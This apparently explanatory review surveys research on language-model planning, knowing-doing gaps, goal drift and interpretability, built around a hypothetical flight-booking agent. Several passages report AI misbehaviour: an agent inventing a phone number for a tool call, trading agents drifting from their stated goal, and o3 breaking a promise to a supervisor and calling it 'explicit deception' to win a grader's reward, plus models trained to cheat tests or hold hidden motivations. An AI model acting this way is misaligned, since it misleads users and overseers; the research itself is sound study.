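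Gemini 3.1 Pro's success after the renaming doesn't seem to depend on recognizing the original domains. Its reasoning text shows that it regularly recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, for example identifying a puzzle about pushing boxes as Sokoban, but never recognized the other four. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost much more on the domains it didn't recognize. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 on the others. Some of that loss may be due to chance, since it solved four more tasks in one domain after the renaming than before.

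Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Some of its failures may therefore be due to this limit.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, went beyond renaming and rewrote Blocksworld as a graph problem in which the model detaches nodes from one place and attaches them to another. Each block became a node, the table became the root, and the hand became a node that could hold one other node at a time. As the tasks required retrieving and stacking more blocks, the classical planner LAMA reached its limit at about 25 target blocks. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for more than 100 target blocks on the plain version. On the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently beyond 150.

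The graph version is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro doesn't need the word "block", but weaker evidence that it can do without familiar concepts, because programmers often write about roots, leaves and parents. The tasks were also conveniently structured, with at most one target block in each tower, so the model could clear the towers one by one without disrupting the others. When Bohnet and colleagues put two target blocks in each tower of plain Blocksworld, the model succeeded about as often, but its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It seems to have lacked an equally good procedure for this harder arrangement.

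### Where weaker models go wrong

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times. Each time, they replaced a larger share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. The possible moves and the shortest plans stayed the same.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans, of 40 | 95% interval |
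|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 (67.5%) | 52% to 80% |
| 25% | 25 (62.5%) | 47% to 76% |
| 50% | 19 (47.5%) | 33% to 63% |
| 75% | 15 (37.5%) | 24% to 53% |
| 100% | 16 (40.0%) | 26% to 55% |

As the names became less familiar, the model wrote more moves that were malformed or broke the rules, though it never refused to answer.

A modest increase in errors per move is enough to produce a drop of 27.5 points, so the drop need not reflect the loss of an ability. The shortest plans for the Blocksworld tasks were typically about four moves long. If each of four moves succeeds independently, lowering the success rate per move from about 91% to 80% reduces the chance of a valid plan from 67.5% to 40%. The scoring may also account for some of the drop. Debnath and colleagues counted a plan as a failure if it used any name outside the new vocabulary, so a model that found the right plan but wrote an old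 name in one line got no credit.

Debnath and colleagues also tested four models on separate sets of plain and disguised tasks. Qwen2.5-72B solved 30% of the plain tasks and 35% of the disguised ones, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B solved 40% of the plain tasks and none of the disguised ones. The researchers have no explanation for the larger model's result. Since the two sets contained different tasks, one set may have been easier for that model. The comparison on the same 40 tasks is more reliable, but it covers only one model, and the researchers make no claim about frontier models.

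A model can fail a renamed task because it misreads the rules or because it reads them correctly but plans badly. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, tried to separate these two causes. Replacing the names in Blocksworld with random English words reduced the success rate from 89% to 56% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 92% to 44% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Names chosen to confuse planners reduced it further, to 33% and 40% respectively. A conventional solver confirmed that the renamed tasks still had solutions.

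They then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out from the rules what each confusing name stood for. On a simple grid task, it recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies it had usually failed to plan with. When the researchers replaced the confusing names with the model's own translations, it planned well again. The results for Blocksworld were similar, though the translation was somewhat harder.

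Obadinma and Zhu see this as a gap between understanding a task and planning in it. DeepSeek-R1 could interpret the rules and produce plans, but often didn't manage both together. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) had suggested a related check, giving the model the translation from disguised names to plain ones. If the model can combine reasoning steps, its results on the two versions should then be much closer.

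However, a proponent of the retrieval view would expect the same result, because translation turns the disguised task back into an ordinary one, for which the model may remember a procedure. The model's success after translating shows that it interpreted the rules correctly, but not whether it then remembered the plan or worked it out.

DeepSeek-R1 did considerably better when it had a chance to correct its mistakes. It solved 56% of the Blocksworld tasks with random words on a single attempt, and 80% with up to three attempts and feedback from a checker. o4-mini improved only from 44% to 52%. The flight agent gets similar feedback when a tool returns an error, but if the error comes after the agent has cancelled the booking, it is too late to keep it.

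### Judging the next action and judging what is reachable

Success rates on whole plans don't show which part of planning is hard for a model. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities needed to answer 1,040 questions from ACPBench Hard, the benchmark on which most models had scored below 65%. The questions came from eight tasks, such as listing the actions that are possible now, predicting the state after an action, and naming a fact that no sequence of actions could make true. Huang and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters.

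They compared several statistical models of the answers. The one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity gives each language model two abilities, and the probability that it answers a question correctly is

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) · σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are its abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ converts a difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, being good at one thing can't make up for being bad at the other. If the factors are 0.95 and 0.2, the language model answers correctly only 19% of the time.

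The first ability is judging individual actions, including whether an action is possible and what it changes. It improved with larger models and with step-by-step reasoning. The second is judging which facts some sequence of actions could make true and which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. This ability barely improved with larger models or with step-by-step reasoning.

An agent that cancels the customer's booking first may know exactly what cancelling does without seeing that it leads to a dead end.

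Keeping notes didn't solve the problem. One condition gave the models a harness that let them record in files which states they had visited, which they still had to explore and which were dead ends. For seven of the eight models with a working set-up, the harness was no better overall than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Qwen3.5-27B was much better at using information about what was reachable than at working it out. With step-by-step reasoning, it answered 56.9% of the questions about reachable facts correctly, and this rose to 70.0% when Huang and colleagues gave it a complete list of what was reachable. It scored only 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly. A false list reduced its accuracy well below what it achieved with no list.

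Huang and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. On questions about the state after an action, the probes scored 88%, so the activations often contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect. On the three tasks that depended most on reachability, the probes scored only about 58% to 71%, which suggests that some of the information was missing or hard to extract. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples of this exact task.

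Huang and colleagues didn't test any proprietary models, so larger models may be better at judging what is reachable. Corrêa and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is proprietary, on Sokoban, a puzzle where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck for good. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu, even though it solved more tasks overall. Dead ends may be part of the reason, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also trailed in a domain about running an elevator, where most wrong moves are easy to undo. Disguising the names made hardly any difference in Sokoban, where Gemini still solved 14 tasks, so the names weren't what made the puzzle hard for it.

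### When a loss would count against understanding

People would surely also plan worse with "attack" and "province" than with "pick up" and "clear". They would have to keep checking what each word required, and they couldn't picture a stack of blocks until they recognized the problem. We wouldn't conclude from their mistakes that they can't plan. So we can't infer much from a drop in a model's performance until we know how large a drop to expect from something that does understand the task.

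Rewording a prompt can have a large effect even when the names stay the same. The latest version of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) covers plans that models wrote between June and September 2026. For tasks about pointing satellites, 57% of the plans worked when the prompt was in a formal planning language, compared with 10% when it was in ordinary prose. Both prompts included one solved example. The exact difference is uncertain because these averages combine strong and weak models and leave out attempts that produced no plan, but it is larger than the drop that Debnath and colleagues found when they replaced every name.

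Using the meaning of words can also help a planner. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested planners on Blocksworld tasks in which the words in the goal no longer matched those in the rules. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved none of them, because it treats unfamiliar words as unknown symbols. A system that used a language model to connect the two vocabularies solved at least 98%. The flight agent also has to connect different vocabularies, since a customer might write "get me out on Friday instead" rather than use the airline's name for the tool.

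The Blocksworld tests are also limited in what they can show about goals, because they disguise the goal along with the actions. The model may have to bring about something like "*a* craves *b*". Success shows that it can work toward a formally stated condition, but not that it understands what a customer wants, which depends on what words ordinarily mean.

When renaming lowers a model's performance, the kind of mistake it makes is more informative than the size of the drop. If the model needs longer to reason, or makes occasional slips that it corrects after an error message, the new names have probably just made the rules harder to read. It is stronger evidence against understanding if the model keeps using the old actions, as the specially trained planner did, or follows the ordinary meaning of a misleading name against the stated rule. The strongest evidence would come from a model that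 correctly answers questions about what each renamed action requires and changes, has plenty of time to reason, and still can't combine the actions into a plan that people can make with the same names.

A better experiment would change the rules as well as the names. Suppose the airline's system now changes flights only for cancelled bookings, so that the agent has to cancel first and then choose the new flight. The usual order no longer works. The two views then predict different results:

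| | An agent that plans from the rules | An agent that relies on familiar names |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names, old rules | Usual plan | Usual plan |
| New names, old rules | Usual plan, perhaps more slowly | Often fails |
| Familiar names, new rule | Cancels, then changes the flight | Tries to change the flight first |
| New names, new rule | Cancels, then changes the flight | Often fails |

The third row is the most informative because nothing in it is hard to read. Cappelen and Dever's altered puzzle about the farmer's boat was an informal version of this test, and ChatGPT still gave the familiar solution.

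To make the results comparable, the experimenter would give models and people the same tasks in all four versions, with several attempts at each. Before planning, everyone would answer a few questions about which calls are possible and what those calls change. The answers would show which agents misread the new rule and which read it correctly but planned as if it weren't there.

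## Do agents use what they know, and keep to the goal?

An agent can know a rule and still ignore it. Suppose the fare for the Friday seat rises to 420 dollars and the flight agent books it anyway, so the customer pays 135 dollars extra. The agent may have mistaken the 100-dollar limit for a rough preference, or it may have got the sum wrong. Or it may have worked out the 135 dollars correctly, with the limit in its input, and booked the seat regardless. Only the first is clearly a failure to understand the request, but the three can't be distinguished from the booking alone. To distinguish them, researchers separately measure what a model knows or can do and compare that with what it does during a task.

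### Noticing a missing value and calling anyway

In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) built pairs of conversations that differ in a single condition. In 300 of the pairs, the user gives every value a tool needs in one version and leaves one out in the other. The agent should call the tool in the first version and ask for the missing value in the second.

Qwen3-8B picked the right function in 97% to 98% of its responses when a call was warranted. When a value was missing, it pointed this out in its reasoning before the action in 95% of responses, but asked the user for the value in only 65%.

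In one of these conversations, a user gives an ID and asks the agent to set up two-factor authentication, a login check that typically sends a code to the user's phone. The tool requires a contact number, which the user hasn't given. The model's reasoning ends with a decision to ask for the number, but the model then calls the tool with +1234567890, which appears nowhere in the conversation. On a real account, the login codes would go to someone else's phone or fail to arrive.

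The model had the information when it wrote the call, because its own reasoning was already part of its input. But the reasoning may not have controlled the call. Many training examples resemble this situation, where a user says "please proceed" to an agent with a suitable tool, and a call comes next in them. The model may have produced the call for that reason. Kambhampati's group warned against treating a model's intermediate text as the cause of what it does, and here the action directly contradicts the text.

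Lu and colleagues then trained the model on about 30,000 constructed situations, many of them paired in this way. One training signal rewards the outcome. A call made before the agent has the missing value earns nothing, and unnecessary extra calls halve the reward. The other signal compares the two versions of a conversation. For each chunk of text *y* that the model writes, a frozen copy of the original model computes

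*r* = log *P*(*y* | actual conversation) − log *P*(*y* | paired conversation)

after reading each version together with a description of the right next steps. The researchers cap *r* at 1 and −1. If the phone number is missing, a sentence proposing to ask for it gets a positive score, because it fits this conversation better than the complete one. A sentence that assumes the number is known gets a negative score, even if the response ends up asking.

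| Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Value available: calls the right function | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Value missing: reasoning mentions this | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Asks the user, having mentioned it | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| Plans to call anyway, having mentioned it | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Calls anyway, having decided to ask or do something else first | 17.4% | 4.5% |

Training hardly changed how often the model noticed the missing value, but it improved what the model did next by 14 points. This is good evidence that noticing and acting are separate.

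Rewarding outcomes alone raised the model's accuracy on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use from 45.5% to 53.0%, but it also made the model slightly more likely to act as though it had a tool when it had none (62.2% of cases, up from 59.8%). With both signals, accuracy reached 55.2% and the rate of imaginary tool use fell to 56.1%. Lu and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and they used another language model to label the reasoning.

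### Saying which tools a task needs

Researchers call this kind of discrepancy a knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) scores knowing and doing separately in a game of repeated choices with unknown payoffs. A model counts as knowing if its written calculation ranks the right option first, and as doing if it then chooses that option.

The gap also appears in much larger models. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Each model was first asked which tools a task required, and was separately left to work on the task freely. On tasks a model can do unaided, such as translation, GPT-5.5 answered that no tool was needed 68% of the time but worked without one only 33% of the time.

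It's debatable whether that is a fault. People who can multiply in their heads still use calculators, and GPT-5.5 got 87% of these tasks right. The gap matters more when a task needs tools. On such tasks, a version of Qwen3-235B that doesn't reason first scored 98.7% for naming the right tools but only 57.3% for using them. The reasoning version scored 97.7% and 97.2%. Writing out its reasoning may have helped the model act on what it knew, although the two versions may also differ in their training.

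A model's actions can be a better guide to what it knows than its statements. On tasks that needed no tools, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B said that none were needed only 8% of the time, but it used none 45% of the time.

Whether a tool is necessary also depends on the model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if that model got the question wrong at least once. By this strict standard, the models made the wrong decision about using a calculator on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. Qwen3-8B mostly used it needlessly, while Llama-3.2-3B needed it but didn't use it on 39% of the questions.

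Cheng, Fan and colleagues used probes to trace most of the mismatches to the step between an internal signal that the model needs a tool and the decision to call one. But a probe can't show that the model was using that signal.

### Comparing performance with ability

An agent can also use its abilities only partly. The flight agent might check only the first two Friday flights it finds and tell the customer that the cheaper one is the cheapest available.

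The ability-adjusted measure that Rajcic and Søgaard discuss comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[*R*(π)] − E[*R*(π₀)]) / (E[*R*(π\*)] − E[*R*(π₀)])

*R* is the score on the task, and E is its average. π is the agent's actual behaviour, π₀ is random choice, and π\* is the best behaviour possible for an agent with the same relevant abilities.

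Suppose two agents each have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. Agent A measures blocks accurately when measuring is its only task, so its towers should average 17 cm, but they average 16 cm. Agent B measures badly, and its towers average 15.8 cm, the height expected from its measuring ability.

- Agent A: (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5
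- Agent B: (15.8 − 15) / (15.8 − 15) = 1

Agent A builds taller towers, but Agent B makes full use of what it can do.

Everitt and colleagues ran this task with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. Every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging *n* measurements divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.2 cm for that block. The agent is told that measurements are noisy and that it can measure as often as it likes.

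To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers gave it only the measuring task and recorded the errors in its estimates. They then simulated 10,000 runs, each time adding errors drawn from this record to the true heights and picking the two blocks that looked tallest. The average true height of those pairs is E[*R*(π\*)]. They used the same method for harder tasks, such as dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and building them while random disturbances interfered.

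Most of the eight models fell short of their own abilities on some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Its towers were uneven because it had the block heights wrong. The longer input of the larger task didn't explain the decline.

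Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and lower ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its measuring ability allowed.

The formula attributes every shortfall to a lack of goal-directedness, which is fair only if the model knows how to combine the parts of the task. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach, although on the harder tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that agents which get most of the individual steps right often fail the whole task. Combining skills may be a separate skill, and a model without it would get a low score even if it were fully goal-directed.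 The lack of such a skill is a weak explanation for the missing measurements, however, because the model only had to repeat an action it had just performed.

Competing goals are a more plausible explanation. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and measuring each block once is a sensible compromise if brevity matters. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people saving energy. Researchers could test this explanation by imposing a stated penalty for each measurement and varying its size. An agent that weighs accuracy against effort should measure more as the penalty falls. If it always measures once, even when there is no penalty, it is probably following a fixed routine.

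The method also assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks. If it underperforms there too, the method underestimates its ability and so overestimates its goal-directedness.

These models are from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's responses. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on current models. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. It finds that models put more effort into tasks they rate as more motivating and do better on them, but it doesn't compute how much of a separately measured ability the models use.

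### Keeping to the goal over a long run

An agent may start out working toward its goal and later work toward something else, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call goal drift in *Technical Report*. They had agents manage a fund in a simulated stock market and told each one either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news reports and emails favouring the goal they had not been given, but none told them to switch.

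The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits. Instructions that called this the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift substantially in every model.

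Agents found it harder to return to a goal after a detour. In another test, they had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted considerably after a detour of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks, even after a detour of 64 quarters, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of the old ones.

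Drift fell sharply in most cases when Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with filler text of the same length, so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past actions with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. This suggests that agents copy what their record shows them doing, much as the models Sinha and colleagues studied seemed to imitate their own mistakes. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

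At the end of the runs, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. From its answers, GPT-4o mini seems to have drifted because it lost track of the goal, not because it knew the goal and failed to act on it.

Newer models rarely drift this way on their own. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-quarter test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably recovered.

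When the models took over after a long detour, most of them invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. They may have failed to act on the goal, or they may have read it differently, because an instruction to maximize profits doesn't obviously require selling the inherited stocks. Menon and colleagues checked this in the simpler takeover test by comparing instructions with and without an explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including stocks already held. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only with the requirement, so its apparent drift probably came from how it interpreted the instruction. Most of the other models did about the same either way.

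An agent may also depart from its instructions because of something else it values. In a second environment, agents were told to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue, while messages and patient deaths gave them reasons to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the instruction, but an agent that put the sickest first instead would probably still have understood it.

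*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) provides some evidence that agents' values affect which instructions they abandon. Coding agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted abandoning instructions that protected either one. If the agents were just forgetting their instructions, they should have abandoned both kinds at about the same rate.

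### The user's goal and the grader's

Reinforcement learning could give an agent another goal of this kind. During training, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's work. The model might learn to do what users want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code, *f*, and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

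grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* − rate of *f* when the grader wants the opposite

Suppose a model used double quotes 80% of the time when it believed the grader preferred them, and 30% of the time when it believed users did. Its gap would be 50 points.

The documents must describe both preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognize that as a test. In Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), one model sides with users because it expects graders to reward that.

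The researchers applied the method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using a training run without safety training. On average, the grader gap grew over the run, while the models' preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The largest effect concerned honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and it can finish its work only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

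| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap rose from 16 to 78 points. The late model had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the main change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

In one run, the late model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done, and reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code, which would fail without the edit. It then promised never to use the tool and used it anyway, calling this "explicit deception" in its reasoning. The researchers picked this example for its clarity. They don't rely on such reasoning as a measure, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and what it does write often doesn't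 match its final action.

This model understood what its developers wanted. It could hardly have called its own action deception without grasping what it had promised. A travel agent who sells a customer an expensive ticket for the commission has also understood the customer. When a language model agent serves a different goal, its behavior is evidence about whose goal it pursues, and may even require a good understanding of the goal it was given.

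The experiment also resembles outcome devaluation. When the researchers changed which outcome earned the grader's approval, the late model changed its behaviour, as a goal-directed animal would. By that standard, the late model was more clearly goal-directed than the early one, but its goal was the grader's approval.

The results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, but the method seems to measure what it should. When the researchers trained models to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its coding tests raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points.

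### Misunderstanding, inability or another goal

For the flight agent that booked the 135-dollar change, a few checks would help separate the explanations:

| Check | It misunderstood the limit | It couldn't work out the cost | It was pursuing something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a 135-dollar change would be acceptable | Says yes | Says no | Says no |
| Give it the fares and the fee and ask for the total | Correct | Often wrong | Correct |
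| Spell out that 100 dollars is a strict limit on the total | Stops booking over the limit | Still makes mistakes | Changes little |
| Change what it believes the airline's grader rewards | Changes little | Changes little | May choose differently |

The test in the last row works only if the other goal concerns the grader. To detect a preference for short conversations, the experimenter would have to vary how many messages each option takes.

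An agent might also know the limit, calculate correctly and have no other apparent goal, yet still occasionally book the seat. The invented phone number looks like such a lapse. Something irrelevant may also have distracted the agent, as the useless key did in the grid worlds. Lapses should be scattered, and a reminder just before the tool call should prevent many of them. If the errors nearly always benefit the airline, or nearly always close the case sooner, a competing goal is the better explanation.

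The experimenter should put these questions to separate copies of the agent, each given the same record up to just before the booking. If the same agent said that 135 dollars was too much and then carried on, its answer would be in its input and might stop it from booking the seat.

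## Are goals and plans represented inside the model?

A flight-booking agent that follows the customer's condition and one that only tries to close cases could handle a thousand requests identically. Failures are ambiguous too, since a wrong booking may come from a false belief rather than a wrong goal. Some researchers therefore want to look for beliefs and goals in the model's activations.

### Beliefs and goals read from the inside

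Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it isn't enough to know which concepts are active in a model. If "Friday" and "100 dollars" are active in the flight agent, it may represent that the Friday seat costs 100 dollars extra, or that the customer won't pay more than that. We also need to know whether the agent takes a statement to be true or is trying to make it true. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's beliefs, goals and similar states as they change. For the flight agent, it might look like this:

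```
Goal:    the customer flies on Friday for at most 100 dollars extra
Belief:  the cheapest Friday seat costs 85 dollars extra
Goal:    the customer agrees to the change
Action:  ask the customer
```

Unlike a file in which the harness stores the agent's goal, this log would come from the model's internal workings.

Philosophers have two main ideas about what makes an internal state represent something: the state carries information about the thing, in that it reliably occurs when the thing is present, or it is used to produce behaviour suited to the thing. Chalmers expects a good theory to need both. Goals are harder to find than beliefs. A researcher looking for a belief about the fare can label each example with the actual fare, but has no independent record of what the agent wants. Labelling examples with the goal in the prompt assumes that the agent adopted that goal.

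Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that internal readings can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A traveller may act as though the train will be late, without believing it, because missing a connection would be expensive. Since this kind of acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief should follow the evidence, Friedman and Duede would vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what the system does. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they liken relying on internal readings alone to trying to discover flight by studying a single feather.

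They are right that a reading gets its meaning partly from behaviour, and Chalmers can accept this. His proposal counts a system's inputs and outputs among the facts to interpret, and what a state does is half of his account of what it represents. Researchers can use behaviour in many situations to learn which states are worth looking for. They can then use the internals to tell apart agents that have behaved alike in every situation so far.

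### Probes and patches

For each token of text, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe estimates the probability that some fact holds from a weighted sum of these numbers:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. A nonlinear probe instead uses a small neural network, which can find more complicated patterns but may also compute part of the answer itself.

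A probe could probably detect whether the customer's limit was 100 or 150 dollars. That would be unsurprising, because the limit is in the text the model has just read, and it wouldn't show that the limit affects the tool calls.

Activation patching tests for such an effect. Suppose the Friday seat costs 135 dollars extra:

1. The researcher runs the model with a limit of 100, and it offers a refund.
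2. The researcher runs it with a limit of 150, saves its activations, and it offers the change.
3. The researcher repeats the run with the limit of 100, but replaces *h* at one layer and one token with the saved version.

If the model now offers the change, the replaced numbers affected its choice. If it still offers a refund, it may not use the information there, or it may have copies elsewhere. A related method called steering adds a fixed list of numbers to *h*, often the average difference in *h* between two kinds of run.

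### Planning the end of a line

The best-known evidence that language models plan ahead comes from rhymes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers could match some patterns of the model's internal activity, called features, to concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

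When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. Injecting "green" after a line about moonlight, for example, produced a line about a meadow. So the planned word influenced the words before it as well as the ending.

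Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are cases where the method worked, so they show that a model can plan this way but not how often it does.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans when an internal representation causes it to write a later word and also to write earlier text that fits that word. Finding a future word in the model's internal state is not enough, because even a program that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output without planning. Qwen-3 14B met both conditions in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where it has to write "an" before "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing these features made the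 correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them in sentences where the model had failed made it more likely. In rhyming couplets, however, even the larger Qwen models seldom planned far ahead.

Information can also be easy to read at a place where the model doesn't use it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, the coming rhyme was readable from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples (interval 48% to 78%), but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change these two models' rhymes, so they seem to have taken the rhyme sound from that word rather than from the line break.

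This makes some other results ambiguous. *What's the Plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. But according to Ma and Rui, the steering in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters works at the last word of the first line, so it may change the sound the model has to match rather than an ending the model has already chosen.

Some evidence comes from a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations indicated that it represented "rabbit" before it reached the end of the line. The method is unsupervised, so researchers don't have to label examples with the goals they expect to find (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., *Natural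 Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors who could read the method's descriptions identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without them. This suggests that the descriptions can reveal a trained-in motivation, although the auditors usually missed it. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and even an accurate description doesn't show that the model uses what it describes.

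### An agent in a grid world

Unlike a model writing rhymes, an agent has to change something outside its own text. Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied such an agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study with the useless key. They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through square grids with 7 to 15 cells on each side. Before each move, the model received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, its own position and the goal. It reasoned briefly and then chose up, down, left or right.

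Arghal and colleagues first looked only at behaviour. The agent chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its success or accuracy, which counts against the idea that it relied on a quirk such as a preference for moving right. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in every run.

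When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward it. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour fits an agent that pursues the stated goal but is also drawn to something that used to be useful.

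They then looked for a map of the grid in the activations. Their probes took the activations from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what was in that cell. Repeating this for every cell produced a complete map. The nonlinear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on grids of size 11. The linear probe identified only 39.1% on those grids, so the activations encoded the map nonlinearly, or the nonlinear probe computed part of the map itself.

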